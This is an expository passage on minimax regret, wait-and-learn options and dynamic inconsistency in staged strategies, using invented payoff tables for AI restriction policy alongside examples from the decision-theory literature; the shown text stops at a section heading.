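# Wait-and-learn options and dynamic inconsistency in regret-based AI strategy

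## Regret, option menus and staged AI strategies

Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between options when nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the possible futures. An option's regret in a given future is how far it falls short of the best available choice in that future. The planner takes the option whose largest regret across all the futures is smallest. The rule dates from the mid-twentieth century, and climate researchers still use it. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), for example, ranks emissions policies by their largest regret across 100 model structures.

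But a policy can also be carried out in stages. A government or an AI company can take a modest step, watch what happens and take a larger step later. Minimax regret can rank such plans too, but a planner who uses it to pick one, and later applies the same rule to the choices that remain, may find that a different plan now ranks first. The planner's choices then lack dynamic consistency, the property that a plan that looks best at the start still looks best at each later stage it reaches.

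### Choosing when forecasts disagree

People who study AI closely disagree about how fast it will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at most of their work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

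Forecasts of AI's importance were also spread out. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with electricity, 24% that it will rank with agriculture and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans. Some of the survey's forecasts were soon outdated. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3 hours and 24 minutes. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had already reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

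Evidence about danger arrives more slowly than new capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the result an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, hold its pace or accelerate dramatically.

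Some official planning now does not use probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for departments to test their policies against. In "Slow Burn", progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems (those that do not act as their makers intended) pose severe risks. The office left estimates of each future's likelihood outside the scope of the work.

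A department with five scenarios and no probabilities still has to make decisions. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the parties to AI governance may be unable to agree on probabilities, and that methods which need such agreement lead either to deadlock over assumptions or to confident plans for a future that does not come. Mengesha instead proposes Robust Decision Making, a set of tools that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the American research organisation RAND. Analysts test candidate strategies against hundreds of plausible futures to find the conditions under which each strategy fails.

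Users of these tools often follow a norm of robust satisficing, which favours strategies that do acceptably well across a wide range of futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, weigh two philosophical challenges to that norm. Minimax regret is more exacting because it ranks every strategy by a single number, its maximum regret. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the suitability of Robust Decision Making and similar techniques for the most advanced AI as largely untested.

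### From payoffs to regret

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) lay out the standard framework in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. A planner chooses from a set of options, knowing which states are possible but not which one is true. A state is one way the uncertain facts might turn out, specified fully enough to determine what each option would yield. The payoff u(f, s) measures how good the result is when the planner chooses option f and the true state is s.

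The planner's first, uncontroversial step is to eliminate any option if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. Several options usually remain, each best in some state, and Dominitz and Manski stress that no method of choosing among them is uniquely correct.

Regret needs one more ingredient, the menu. This is the set of options, M, against which the planner judges a choice. The benchmark for a state is the best payoff that any option in the menu would have given there, and regret is the distance below it:

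regret of f in s = (max over g in M of u(g, s)) − u(f, s)

An option's maximum regret is the largest of these figures over all states. Minimax regret selects the option with the smallest maximum regret.

Savage (1951) proposed the rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, a review of a book by the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald had studied maximin, which chooses the option with the best worst-case payoff, and Savage objected that looking only at worst cases was too pessimistic. The more familiar expected-value rule weights each payoff by the probability of its state and adds up the results, so the planner must supply the probabilities.

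The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the rules. There are two possible states: "danger", in which the next generation of AI systems will do grave harm unless someone restrains it, and "safe", in which it won't do such harm even if unrestrained. The planner can proceed or restrict now. Proceeding leads to a loss of 10 in danger and no loss in safe. Restricting leads to a loss of 4 in either state, because it gives up some of the technology's benefits.

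*Illustration: two AI strategies, two states*

| | Payoff in danger | Payoff in safe | Regret in danger | Regret in safe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Restrict now | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Benchmark | −4 | 0 | | | |

In the dangerous state, proceeding yields −10 and restricting yields −4, so proceeding has a regret of 6. In the safe state, restricting yields 4 less than proceeding, so restricting has a regret of 4. These are the maximum regrets for each option, so minimax regret selects "restrict now".

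Maximin also selects restricting, since its worst case is −4 rather than −10. An expected-value planner would restrict only if the probability of danger exceeded 40%, because above that the expected loss from proceeding is greater than the certain loss of 4 from restricting.

Maximin and minimax regret recommend different options when the loss from restricting is large enough. Suppose that loss is 7 instead of 4. A maximin planner still restricts, because restricting has the better worst case whenever its loss is below 10. A minimax-regret planner proceeds now, because proceeding has a maximum regret of 3 and restricting has one of 7. The minimax-regret planner switches at a loss of 5, as would an expected-value planner who gave the two states even odds. Minimax regret and expected value with even odds always agree when there are two options and two states, so a planner who uses minimax regret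 on such a table in effect gives danger a probability of one half.

Adding a third option can make minimax regret and expected value lead to different choices. Governments argue about whether to speed AI up, and RAND has published a mathematical model in which the strategic choice is whether to accelerate the development of AGI. Suppose, again for illustration, that "accelerate" joins the original menu with payoffs of −12 in danger and 3 in safe, where the 3 represents the gains from arriving first. The benchmark in the safe state rises from 0 to 3, which raises the regret of restricting there to 7. The maximum regret of proceeding stays at 6, and accelerating has a regret of 8 in danger. Minimax regret therefore selects "proceed", although an expected-value planner with even odds would still restrict.

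The payoffs of proceeding and restricting are the same as before, and the planner does not want to accelerate. Yet adding the option to accelerate has reversed the choice between them. This could not happen under maximin or expected value, where an option's score depends only on its own payoffs. Anyone who ranks AI strategies by regret has to decide which options belong in the menu, and reconsider whenever the set of available options changes.

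The list of states needs the same care. Dominitz and Manski point out that the chosen action can depend heavily on which states the planner includes, even when the options, payoffs and rule stay fixed. They warn against listing so few states that the planner assumes knowledge nobody has, or so many that the planner ignores credible information. In the two-option table, proceeding would carry no regret for a planner who crossed out danger. New evidence can justify crossing out a state, and some strategies are built around the hope of getting such evidence.

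### Strategies that act in steps

A staged strategy is a plan carried out in steps, where later steps can depend on what the planner observes along the way. The simplest kind is a wait-and-learn option, in which the planner waits and observes before choosing. A signpost is a quantity the planner watches for evidence about which future is unfolding, and a trigger is the value of the signpost at which a planned action is due. METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete is a plausible signpost. A government might let developers proceed under monitoring and plan to restrict them once that measure passes a stated number of hours.

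The computer scientists Halpern and Leung (2015), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, show how a staged strategy fits into a regret calculation. They define a plan as a choice of action for every situation the planner might reach, so the plan and the true state together determine the path and the final outcome. A staged strategy therefore has a payoff in each state, like any other option. It gets its own row in the table, and the regret formula applies to it unchanged.

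Their definition requires a plan to prescribe the same action in any two situations that the planner cannot tell apart. "Restrict if the signpost passes the trigger" meets this requirement, but "restrict if AI is dangerous" does not, because the planner cannot observe danger directly. The requirement keeps analysts from assuming foresight that the planner lacks, so a plan that relies on a poor signpost will show poor payoffs in some states. Where the signpost is good and delay does little harm, a wait-and-learn row can have a smaller maximum regret than acting at once or never acting.

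Moving in steps is appealing partly because it keeps choices available. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, and to preserve as many long-term options as it can. But even a cautious first step rules out some options. A country that lets developers proceed for two years can no longer choose to restrict them from the beginning. Halpern and Leung use the term "forgone opportunity" for a plan that was available at the start but that the planner's own earlier actions have ruled out. The term used here is "forgone option".

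### Planned changes and reversals

Suppose the government adopts the monitored plan, the signpost crosses its trigger in the second year, and the government restricts. This changes its policy but not its plan, which included the restriction from the start. A plan can also include loosening the rules. Mengesha notes that the AI developer Anthropic has allowed for lower safeguards if another actor passes a capability threshold without them. Mengesha regards this as a relaxation of commitments, but a company that lowered its safeguards under such a clause would still be carrying out its plan.

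Suppose instead that the signpost crosses the trigger, but before acting, the government recalculates its regret over the remaining options and finds that it now prefers to let developers carry on. This is a preference reversal. Halpern and Leung's exact test for the absence of reversals is that any plan among the best at one point must also be among the best at every later point where the planner can still carry it out. The test allows the planner to drop a plan that has become impossible, or to rank a new plan equal to the old one.

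Other failures can look like a preference reversal from outside. A government may give way to lobbying even though it still thinks restriction is best. As one remedy for broken promises of this kind, Mengesha proposes bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act on their declared triggers. Something may also happen that no state on the original list covered, so the planner faces a new problem and needs a new table. A preference reversal can happen even when the planner foresaw the signal, received it and has every means of acting on it, because the calculation now gives a different result.

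Halpern and Leung observe that if planners who maximise expected value update their probabilities in the standard way, the plan that was best at the start remains best. Minimax regret does not guarantee this in general. By the second stage, the signpost may have ruled out some states, and the first step will have closed some options, so a planner who recalculates may be measuring regret against a different benchmark from the one that favoured the plan. A planner who adopted a staged strategy because it had the smallest maximum regret may therefore find that it no longer does when the trigger arrives.

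## When a wait-and-learn option lowers maximum regret

In the two-option illustration, restricting now minimizes the planner's maximum regret, at 4. That regret arises in the safe state, where the restriction is unnecessary. A planner who learned which state is true before choosing could avoid it, but learning takes time and delay has downsides.

### The full table

Suppose the planner lets developers continue for a limited period, watches a signpost, and then either restricts or proceeds. In this illustration, restricting after the wait yields −6 in the danger case and −5 in the safe case, while proceeding yields −11 and −1. Waiting lowers every payoff by 1, and restricting late in the danger case lowers that payoff by another 1 because some of the harm has already happened.

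A perfect signpost crosses its trigger in the danger state and stays below it in the safe state. A planner who follows it gets −6 in the danger state and −1 in the safe state.

*Illustration: the AI table with a wait-and-learn option and a perfect signpost*

| | Payoff in danger | Payoff in safe | Regret in danger | Regret in safe | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
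| Restrict now | −4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait, then restrict regardless | −6 | −5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Wait, then proceed regardless | −11 | −1 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Wait, then follow the signpost | −6 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Benchmark | −4 | 0 | | | |

Following the signpost has a maximum regret of 2, half that of restricting now. The reduction comes entirely from acting on the evidence, because waiting and then restricting or proceeding regardless is worse in both states than taking the same action immediately.

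A maximin planner would restrict now even with a perfect signpost, because the worst payoff is −6 under the staged plan and −4 under restricting now. The staged plan avoids a needless restriction in the safe state, but this doesn't affect the maximin choice because the plan's worst payoff doesn't occur in that state.

### Why the other options keep their regrets

Adding the options to wait leaves the benchmark row unchanged, so they cannot raise the minimax value, which is the smallest maximum regret on the menu.

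The proof is short. Let b(s) be the benchmark that the original menu M sets in state s. Add a set of new options N, none of which pays more than b(s) in any state. Then for every state s,

max over g in M ∪ N of u(g, s) = b(s)

The benchmark stays the same, so the regrets of the options in M don't change. The planner still picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, and adding options cannot raise that minimum. It falls if some new option's regret is below the old minimum in every state. In the AI table, such an option needs a payoff above −8 in danger and above −4 in safe.

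*Maximin Safety* (2015) includes this property, called independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, among the axioms that characterise regret. Adding an option that is not strictly the best in any state does not change the ranking of the others.

Wait-and-learn options often meet the condition, because someone who knew the state would usually act at once. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), for example, model the choice between adopting a policy and studying it further in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*. They measure regret against a decision-maker who knows the policy's true effect, decides immediately and pays nothing for research.

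The condition fails if waiting makes a later action better than any early one. In the model of business adoption in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a firm that installs AI now captures only part of later technical progress, so waiting can be the best choice even with hindsight. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) shows how adding an option that is best in some state can affect regret, using an example with two states and three options, f, g and h.

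| | Payoffs | Regrets when the menu is f and g | Regrets when the menu is f, g and h |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | (2, 2) | (2, 0), maximum 2 | (2, 3), maximum 3 |
| g | (4, 1) | (0, 1), maximum 1 | (0, 4), maximum 4 |
| h | (−1, 5) | | (5, 0), maximum 5 |

Without h, the planner picks g and the minimax regret is 1. Adding h, the best option in the second state, raises the benchmark there from 2 to 5. The minimax regret rises to 3 and the planner switches to f, even though h has the largest maximum regret of the three options. If h later becomes unavailable, the choice can return to g. The option to accelerate had the same effect on the AI menu, raising the minimax regret from 4 to 6.

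Economists call this a failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) uses such failures to identify the ambiguity that a decision-maker perceives. Hayashi explains the dependence on the menu by arguing that a choice is wrong in a given state only if the menu included something better for that state.

The minimax value can rise without leaving the planner worse off. Option g still yields (4, 1) after h is added, but the planner now measures regret against a higher benchmark. Maximum regrets from two menus are therefore comparable only if the benchmark is the same for both.

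When the benchmark condition fails, the planner loses the guarantee that the added option won't raise the value, but the value doesn't always rise. Suppose research done during the wait reduces the loss from restriction, so that a late restriction in danger yields −2. The staged plan then yields (−2, −1), the benchmark in danger rises to −2, and the plan's maximum regret is only 1.

### Signposts that make mistakes

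Real signposts can be wrong. Let m be the miss rate, the probability that the signpost stays below its trigger although the state is danger. Let a be the false-alarm rate, the probability that it crosses the trigger although the state is safe. A planner who follows the signpost then has these expected payoffs:

- in danger, −6(1 − m) − 11m = −6 − 5m
- in safe, −1(1 − a) − 5a = −1 − 4a

Relative to the benchmark, expected regret is 2 + 5m in the danger state and 1 + 4a in the safe state. Each expression is the loss from delay plus the probability of an error times the loss from that error. The second term is the standard form of regret for decisions based on data, which *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) sets out.

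Waiting has lower maximum regret than restricting now if both figures are below 4, which requires m below 0.4 and a below 0.75. The planner can tolerate more false alarms than misses because delay adds less regret in the safe state, and a false alarm adds 4 units of regret while a miss adds 5.

The planner may have some control over the two rates, since a lower trigger produces fewer misses but more false alarms. Suppose a high trigger gives a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and a low trigger gives 10% and 40%. The high trigger leads to expected regrets of 3.5 in danger and 1.4 in safe, while the low one leads to 2.5 and 2.6. Minimax regret favours the low trigger, whose maximum is 2.6 and whose two regrets are nearly equal. This fits a general pattern that *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes for choices between an innovation and the status quo, in which the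 best cutoff makes the largest regret from wrongly adopting equal to the largest regret from wrongly rejecting.

Beating "restrict now" may be too easy a test for a wait-and-learn option, because a planner who can randomise or divide a policy can also lower regret by doing so. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the minimax regret for two actions when the planner can randomise. It is AB/(A + B), where A is the most by which the first action can beat the second, and B is the most by which the second can beat the first. Proceeding beats restricting by 4 in the safe state and loses to it by 6 in the danger state, so the minimax regret is 24/10, or 2.4. The planner achieves this by restricting with probability 60%.

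A perfect signpost has a maximum regret of 2, which is lower than this hedge's 2.4, but the low trigger's 2.6 is higher. A planner who relies on the signpost alone does better than the hedge only if m is below 0.08 and a is below 0.35. The hedge may be unrealistic, however, because few governments would decide AI policy by lottery. Restricting 60% of developers would be equivalent only if it removed 60% of the harm, and one unrestricted developer might be enough to cause all of it.

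### Averaging errors or treating them as scenarios

So far the planner has averaged over the signpost's errors within each state. A scenario planner might instead treat each combination of state and signal as a separate scenario, which gives four: danger with a correct signal, danger with a miss, safe with a correct signal, and safe with a false alarm.

If there is danger and the signpost misses it, the planner waits and then proceeds, for a payoff of −11. The benchmark is still −4, so the regret is 7. A false alarm gives a regret of 5. The staged plan's maximum regret is therefore 7, which is higher than that of restricting now (4) or proceeding (6). This calculation doesn't use the error rates, so a signpost that missed one danger in a million would give the same maximum regret as one that missed half of them.

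Averaging follows Wald's tradition. The planner commits to a rule before seeing the data and, as *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes, evaluates it by its performance across repeated samples. An intermediate criterion, from *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023), judges a rule by a chosen quantile of its results instead of the mean. A planner who used this criterion to disregard errors rarer than 5% would assign the staged plan a maximum regret of 2 if both error rates were below 5%, and 7 if the miss rate were above 5%.

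The two extreme treatments differ in what they assume about the error rates. Suppose the planner knows only that the miss rate is between zero and some upper bound. In the worst case it equals the bound, so expected regret in danger is 2 plus five times the bound. If the bound is 1, that regret is 7, the same as when a miss is treated as a separate scenario. Treating it that way therefore amounts to assuming that nothing is known about how often the signpost fails. To justify the staged plan, the planner needs only evidence that the miss rate is below 40% and the false-alarm rate below 75%, not a precise estimate of either.

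Past cases supply such evidence for many medical tests. Designers of a signpost for catastrophic AI risk have no comparable record of past catastrophes, so they have to argue for a bound from experiments and near misses. If they can't, the regret of 7 fairly describes the planner's position.

Collecting more signals helps less than one might expect when their quality is unknown. *Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) studies a decision-maker who draws repeated signals about a two-valued state without knowing how accurate they are. It measures regret against an observer who knows the signals' accuracy but not the state. With even prior odds, squared-error losses and a single signal that could be anything from worthless to perfect, the decision-maker minimises maximum regret by assigning probability 3/4 to the state the signal favours, halfway between ignoring the signal and trusting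 it fully.

Che and colleagues have the decision-maker settle on one rule that covers every possible set of signals. Maximum regret stays above zero however many signals arrive, because the worst case is a source whose signals are barely informative. If the true source is fixed and even slightly informative, the decision-maker eventually learns the state, though more slowly than someone who knew the source's accuracy. They also consider picking a new worst-case source after each result, in which case maximum regret doesn't fall as the sample grows. Treating each signal error as a scenario has a similar drawback, because better evidence never improves the plan's score as long as an error remains possible.

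### How much delay is too much

Suppose the signpost is again perfect, but the loss from delay can vary. D is the loss from restricting late instead of immediately in the danger state, and C is the loss from proceeding late instead of immediately in the safe state. The staged plan's maximum regret is the larger of D and C. In the table, D is 2 and C is 1. Waiting no longer lowers maximum regret once either reaches 4.

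D includes the harm done while the planner watches and the harm done during the lead time, the time between deciding on a restriction and its taking effect. If the lead time is long, D can therefore be large even when the wait is short.

Signal errors reduce the delay a planner can accept. If proceeding late in danger still yields −11, a miss produces 7 − D more regret than a correct signal, and expected regret in danger is D + m(7 − D). Keeping it below 4 requires D to be below 3.25 when the miss rate is 20%, and below 2 when it is 40%. Once the miss rate reaches about 57%, waiting doesn't lower maximum regret even if D is zero.

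Epanomeritakis and Viviano turn this kind of break-even cost into a general statistic, the "A-value". Their planner has an estimate of a policy's net benefit and can adopt the policy, reject it, or pay for another study before deciding. Under minimax regret, the planner should adopt the policy if the estimate is strongly positive, reject it if the estimate is strongly negative, and study further if the estimate falls in between. The A-value is the cost below which the planner should run another study instead of deciding immediately.

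Epanomeritakis and Viviano's results suggest that waiting is worth a lot in a few cases and very little in most. They reanalysed 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming that each programme would cost $10 million to roll out and that any new study would be as precise as the first. The median A-value was about $3,500, but the mean was $310,000. Under their rule, a $500,000 follow-up study would be worth running for only three of the programmes.

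Two of their assumptions matter for AI. The first is that the planner commits in advance to the whole rule, and the second is that the loss from waiting doesn't depend on whether the policy is good. They defend the second assumption for delays that are short compared with the period over which a policy has its effects. It would be a poor approximation wherever the loss from waiting is largest in the state the planner is worried about, as it is in the AI table.

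### Option value with probabilities

Economists had a theory of waiting for planners who are willing to use probabilities. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Claude Henry in the same year analyze decisions such as whether to develop a wild area when development is permanent and its consequences will become clearer later. A planner who replaces the uncertain future benefits with their averages will be too ready to develop at once. The correction, called quasi-option value, requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, according to the OECD.

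Fisher (1997) gives a short proof in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this value is never negative. A planner who will learn the state before acting can choose the best action for each state, so their expected payoff is at least as high as that of the best single action chosen without learning.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* popularized real options, a related idea from finance. An opportunity to invest resembles a financial option because the holder may invest later but doesn't have to. Fisher argued that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is equivalent to quasi-option value. Traeger (2013) shows in *What's the Option?* that they differ. Quasi-option value is the value of learning given that the planner postpones, whereas Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from being able to postpone.

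In the AI illustration, the quasi-option value is four times the net gain from being able to wait. With even odds of danger, waiting and then following a perfect signpost has an expected payoff of −3.5, while waiting without a signpost and then restricting has an expected payoff of −5.5. The quasi-option value is the difference, 2. But the planner could also restrict now for −4, so the net gain from being able to wait is only 0.5.

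Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, trace an earlier dispute to this confusion. The advantage of postponing over acting now can be negative, even though quasi-option value cannot. In the AI table, an expected-value planner with a perfect signpost should wait only if the probability of danger is between 20% and 60%, proceed at once if it is lower, and restrict at once if it is higher.

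*Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) explains that the expected value of perfect information measures the expected regret that the information would remove. At even odds, restricting now has an expected regret of 2, so perfect information would be worth 2 if it arrived immediately and without any loss. Delay takes away an average of 1.5, which leaves the net gain of 0.5.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, shows how irreversibility can make waiting valuable, using the example of a firm that can build a widget factory for $800. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50 with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Investing now has an expected net value of $300, compared with $386 for waiting a year and investing only if the price rises. If the firm could sell the factory next year for what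 it paid, it would have no reason to wait, because it could build now and sell if the price fell. Pindyck adds that irreversibility matters here only because the firm can also delay.

Minimax regret also favors waiting. If the firm builds and the price falls, its regret is $200. If it waits and the price rises, its regret is about $27, the value lost by starting a year late. Because the price is equally likely to rise or fall, both rules switch to building at once at the same point, when the factory costs less than about $642. If the chance of a rise were above 88%, an expected-value planner would build the $800 factory at once, but a minimax-regret planner would still wait because that rule doesn't use probabilities.

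Expected value also needs no benchmark condition, since adding a wait-and-learn option can never reduce the best score available.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

In the factory example, waiting keeps choices open. Environmental policy is harder because acting and waiting can both be irreversible. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes a reason to wait, since nobody can recover the costs of regulation if the problem turns out to be minor, and a reason to act early, since environmental damage may be permanent.

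Irreversible damage makes the possibility of bad news especially important. A government can relax its limits if pollution turns out to be less harmful than expected, but if it turns out to be worse, tighter limits cannot remove what has already accumulated. In his review of climate studies, Pindyck found that studies that left out catastrophes gave some support to moving slowly. Studies that included them could favour earlier and stricter action, but the catastrophes were largely assumed rather than inferred from evidence. He concluded that research up to 2006 had not settled which effect was stronger.

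AI policy has both kinds of irreversibility. A company cannot recall published model weights, and a research team broken up by a ban may not re-form. In the AI table, permanent harm is counted in D. If D rises from 2 to 4, a minimax-regret planner becomes indifferent between waiting and restricting now, and above 4 the planner restricts now. An expected-value planner would still wait at 4 if the probability of danger were between about 33% and 43%, because that planner weights the irreversible harm by its probability.

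A staged plan can also begin with restriction, which the planner lifts if the signpost shows that AI is safe. With a perfect signpost, the payoffs might be −4 if AI is dangerous and −1.5 if it is safe, where 1.5 is the benefit lost during the pause. The maximum regret is then 1.5, lower than the 2 from letting developers carry on while the planner watches. This plan is better if restrictions are easier to undo than the harm from waiting, but not if temporary restrictions tend to become permanent.

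Whether waiting lowers maximum regret also depends on evidence continuing to arrive during the pause. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish information that research can supply without development from information that only development can supply. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without clearing the forest, but an oil company has to drill to learn whether an offshore field is worth exploiting. If only development can supply the information, the case for some development becomes stronger. How much is needed depends on how quickly the information comes, and a few exploratory wells may be enough. For AI, the corresponding question is how much a planner can learn from laboratory tests and small trials, and how much only from wide release.

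## Why a regret-minimiser abandons its own plan at the second stage

A staged plan lowers maximum regret only if the planner later carries it out. Hayashi shows that a regret-minimising planner may abandon the plan either because options have closed or because new evidence has arrived. Auster and Che (2025) identify the same two causes in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, a study of how people search among unfamiliar options.

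Hayashi has the planner choose afresh at each stage, considering only the options still open and the states still possible. On this consequentialist view of choice, as Halpern and Leung put it, caring about forgone options is irrational. The view causes problems for a regret-minimiser, even though it sounds sensible.

### When an option lapses

Hayashi's earlier example can illustrate this with AI policies. Suppose act f is a set of staged controls, g is fast deployment and h is a moratorium. The payoffs are Hayashi's, and the policy labels are only illustrative.

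*Illustration: Hayashi's payoffs read as AI policies*

| | Payoff in safe | Payoff in danger | Maximum regret, all three open | Maximum regret, moratorium lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged controls (f) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Fast deployment (g) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Moratorium (h) | −1 | 5 | 5 | |

This year the government must either impose the moratorium or leave development open. If it leaves development open, it will choose next year between staged controls and fast deployment, and by then it will be too late for a moratorium. Staged controls have the smallest maximum regret of the three, so the government leaves development open, intending to introduce them. A year later it prefers fast deployment, even though it has learned nothing new.

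Losing the moratorium as an option lowers the benchmark in the danger state from 5 to 2, which removes most of the regret of fast deployment. Staged controls benefit less because they still have a regret of 2 in the safe state.

The government has ended up with a worse policy by its original standard, because fast deployment had a maximum regret of 4 against the full menu. If the world turns out to be dangerous, the government gets 1 instead of the 2 it had planned for.

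With the other payoffs unchanged, the reversal happens when the moratorium would yield between 3 and 7 in the dangerous state. Below 3, the government would favour fast deployment from the start, and above 7 it would impose the moratorium at once. In between, the moratorium is attractive enough to make the government cautious, but not enough for the government to choose it.

Expected value and maximin avoid this pattern because they don't depend on the menu. Staged controls don't have the highest expected payoff at any probability of danger, so an expected-value planner would never leave development open to introduce them. A maximin planner would choose staged controls in both years.

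Hayashi uses minimax regret because it is the most familiar rule of its kind. The same conflict can arise under any rule where removing an unchosen option changes the choice among the rest.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) gives the example of a diner who is allergic either to MSG or to basil but does not know which. All the food at the Italian restaurant contains traces of basil. The Chinese restaurant serves stir-fry, which contains MSG, and plain rice, which doesn't. At the start, the plan to go to the Chinese restaurant and order rice has the smallest maximum regret, 5. Once the diner has arrived, Italian food is no longer available. Stir-fry now has a regret of 2 and rice a regret of 3, so the diner orders the stir-fry.

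Stir-fry harms a diner who is allergic to MSG. Italian food was the best choice in that case, so its availability increased the regret of choosing stir-fry. The moratorium likewise increased the regret of fast deployment in the case where fast deployment does harm. When such an option is no longer available, the riskier of the remaining choices looks better than it did before.

### The student who puts off studying

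Halpern and Leung use the same effect to explain procrastination. A student has an exam in two days and doesn't know whether it will be hard or easy. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. Playing is worth p₁ on the first day and p₂ on the second. Studying affects her payoff only if the exam is hard. In that case she gains g₁ if she studied on both days and loses g₂ if she never studied.

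The example requires two conditions on these numbers:

- 2p₁ + p₂ > g₁ > p₁ + p₂
- 2p₂ > g₂ > p₂

The first condition means that, if the exam is hard, studying on both days is slightly better than playing on both. The second means that the penalty for never studying is greater than the pleasure of playing on the second day, but less than twice that pleasure. The values p₁ = 3, p₂ = 4, g₁ = 9 and g₂ = 6 meet both conditions.

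*Illustration: the student's plans with values that meet Halpern and Leung's conditions*

| | Payoff if easy | Payoff if hard | Maximum regret on day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Play, then study | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Play on both days | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Benchmark | 7 | 9 | |

On the first day, "play, then study" has the smallest maximum regret, so she plays. On the second day she can no longer study on both days, so the benchmark for a hard exam falls from 9 to 3. Studying now has a regret of 4, the pleasure she would miss if the exam were easy. Playing has a regret of 2, so she plays again.

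In general, studying on the second day has a regret of p₂ and playing has a regret of g₂ − p₂, which is smaller than p₂ under the second condition. If she had kept the forgone option in the comparison, the regrets would have been g₁ − p₁ for studying and g₁ + g₂ − p₁ − p₂ for playing. With these numbers they are 6 and 8, so she would have studied as planned.

The student has neither present bias nor weakness of will, the usual explanations for putting things off. She values play and marks the same way on both days. A government that tolerates a technology this year, intending to regulate it next year, could make the same mistake if its payoffs had the same structure.

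### When news arrives as well

Staged AI strategies usually involve learning as well as closing options, and Hayashi's second example has both. An investor holds a stock and can sell it now or after one period; otherwise he has to sell it at the end of the second period. In the first period the price rises by 5 or falls by 7. After a rise, it then rises by another 14 or falls by 4. After a fall, it rises by 11 or falls by another 9.

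*Hayashi's investor: net gain on each price path*

| | Up, up | Up, down | Down, up | Down, down | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold throughout | 19 | 1 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Hold, then sell if the price falls | 19 | 1 | −7 | −7 | 11 |
| Hold, then sell if the price rises | 5 | 5 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Hold, then sell regardless | 5 | 5 | −7 | −7 | 14 |
| Sell at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
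| Benchmark | 19 | 5 | 4 | 0 | |

The best plan is to hold the stock and sell it if the news is bad, which has a maximum regret of 11. This is a wait-and-learn strategy with a trigger, and its signpost is a price that the investor observes perfectly.

Suppose the price falls. Only two paths remain possible, and he can no longer sell at the start. If he sells now and the price recovers, he will have −7 when he could have had 4, a regret of 11. If he holds and the price falls further, he will have −16 when he could have had −7, a regret of 9. So he holds, even though the price has reached the trigger he set for selling.

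If he still counted selling at the start as an option, the benchmark after two falls would be 0 instead of −7. Holding would then have a regret of 16 and selling 11, so he would sell as planned. When he drops that option, he stops comparing his position with having avoided the loss altogether, so a further loss looks less serious.

He would change his mind even without the bad news. Suppose he recalculates just after the chance to sell at the start has passed and before the price moves. Holding throughout now has a maximum regret of 9, while the original plan to sell on bad news still has one of 11. He has already abandoned that plan, but his behaviour doesn't show it until the price falls, so anyone who looked only then would miss when the reversal happened.

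### When the signpost can be wrong

The student and the investor would have kept to their plans if they had included forgone options in the comparison. In the AI table, a regret-minimiser who includes those options still abandons the monitored plan once the signpost can be wrong.

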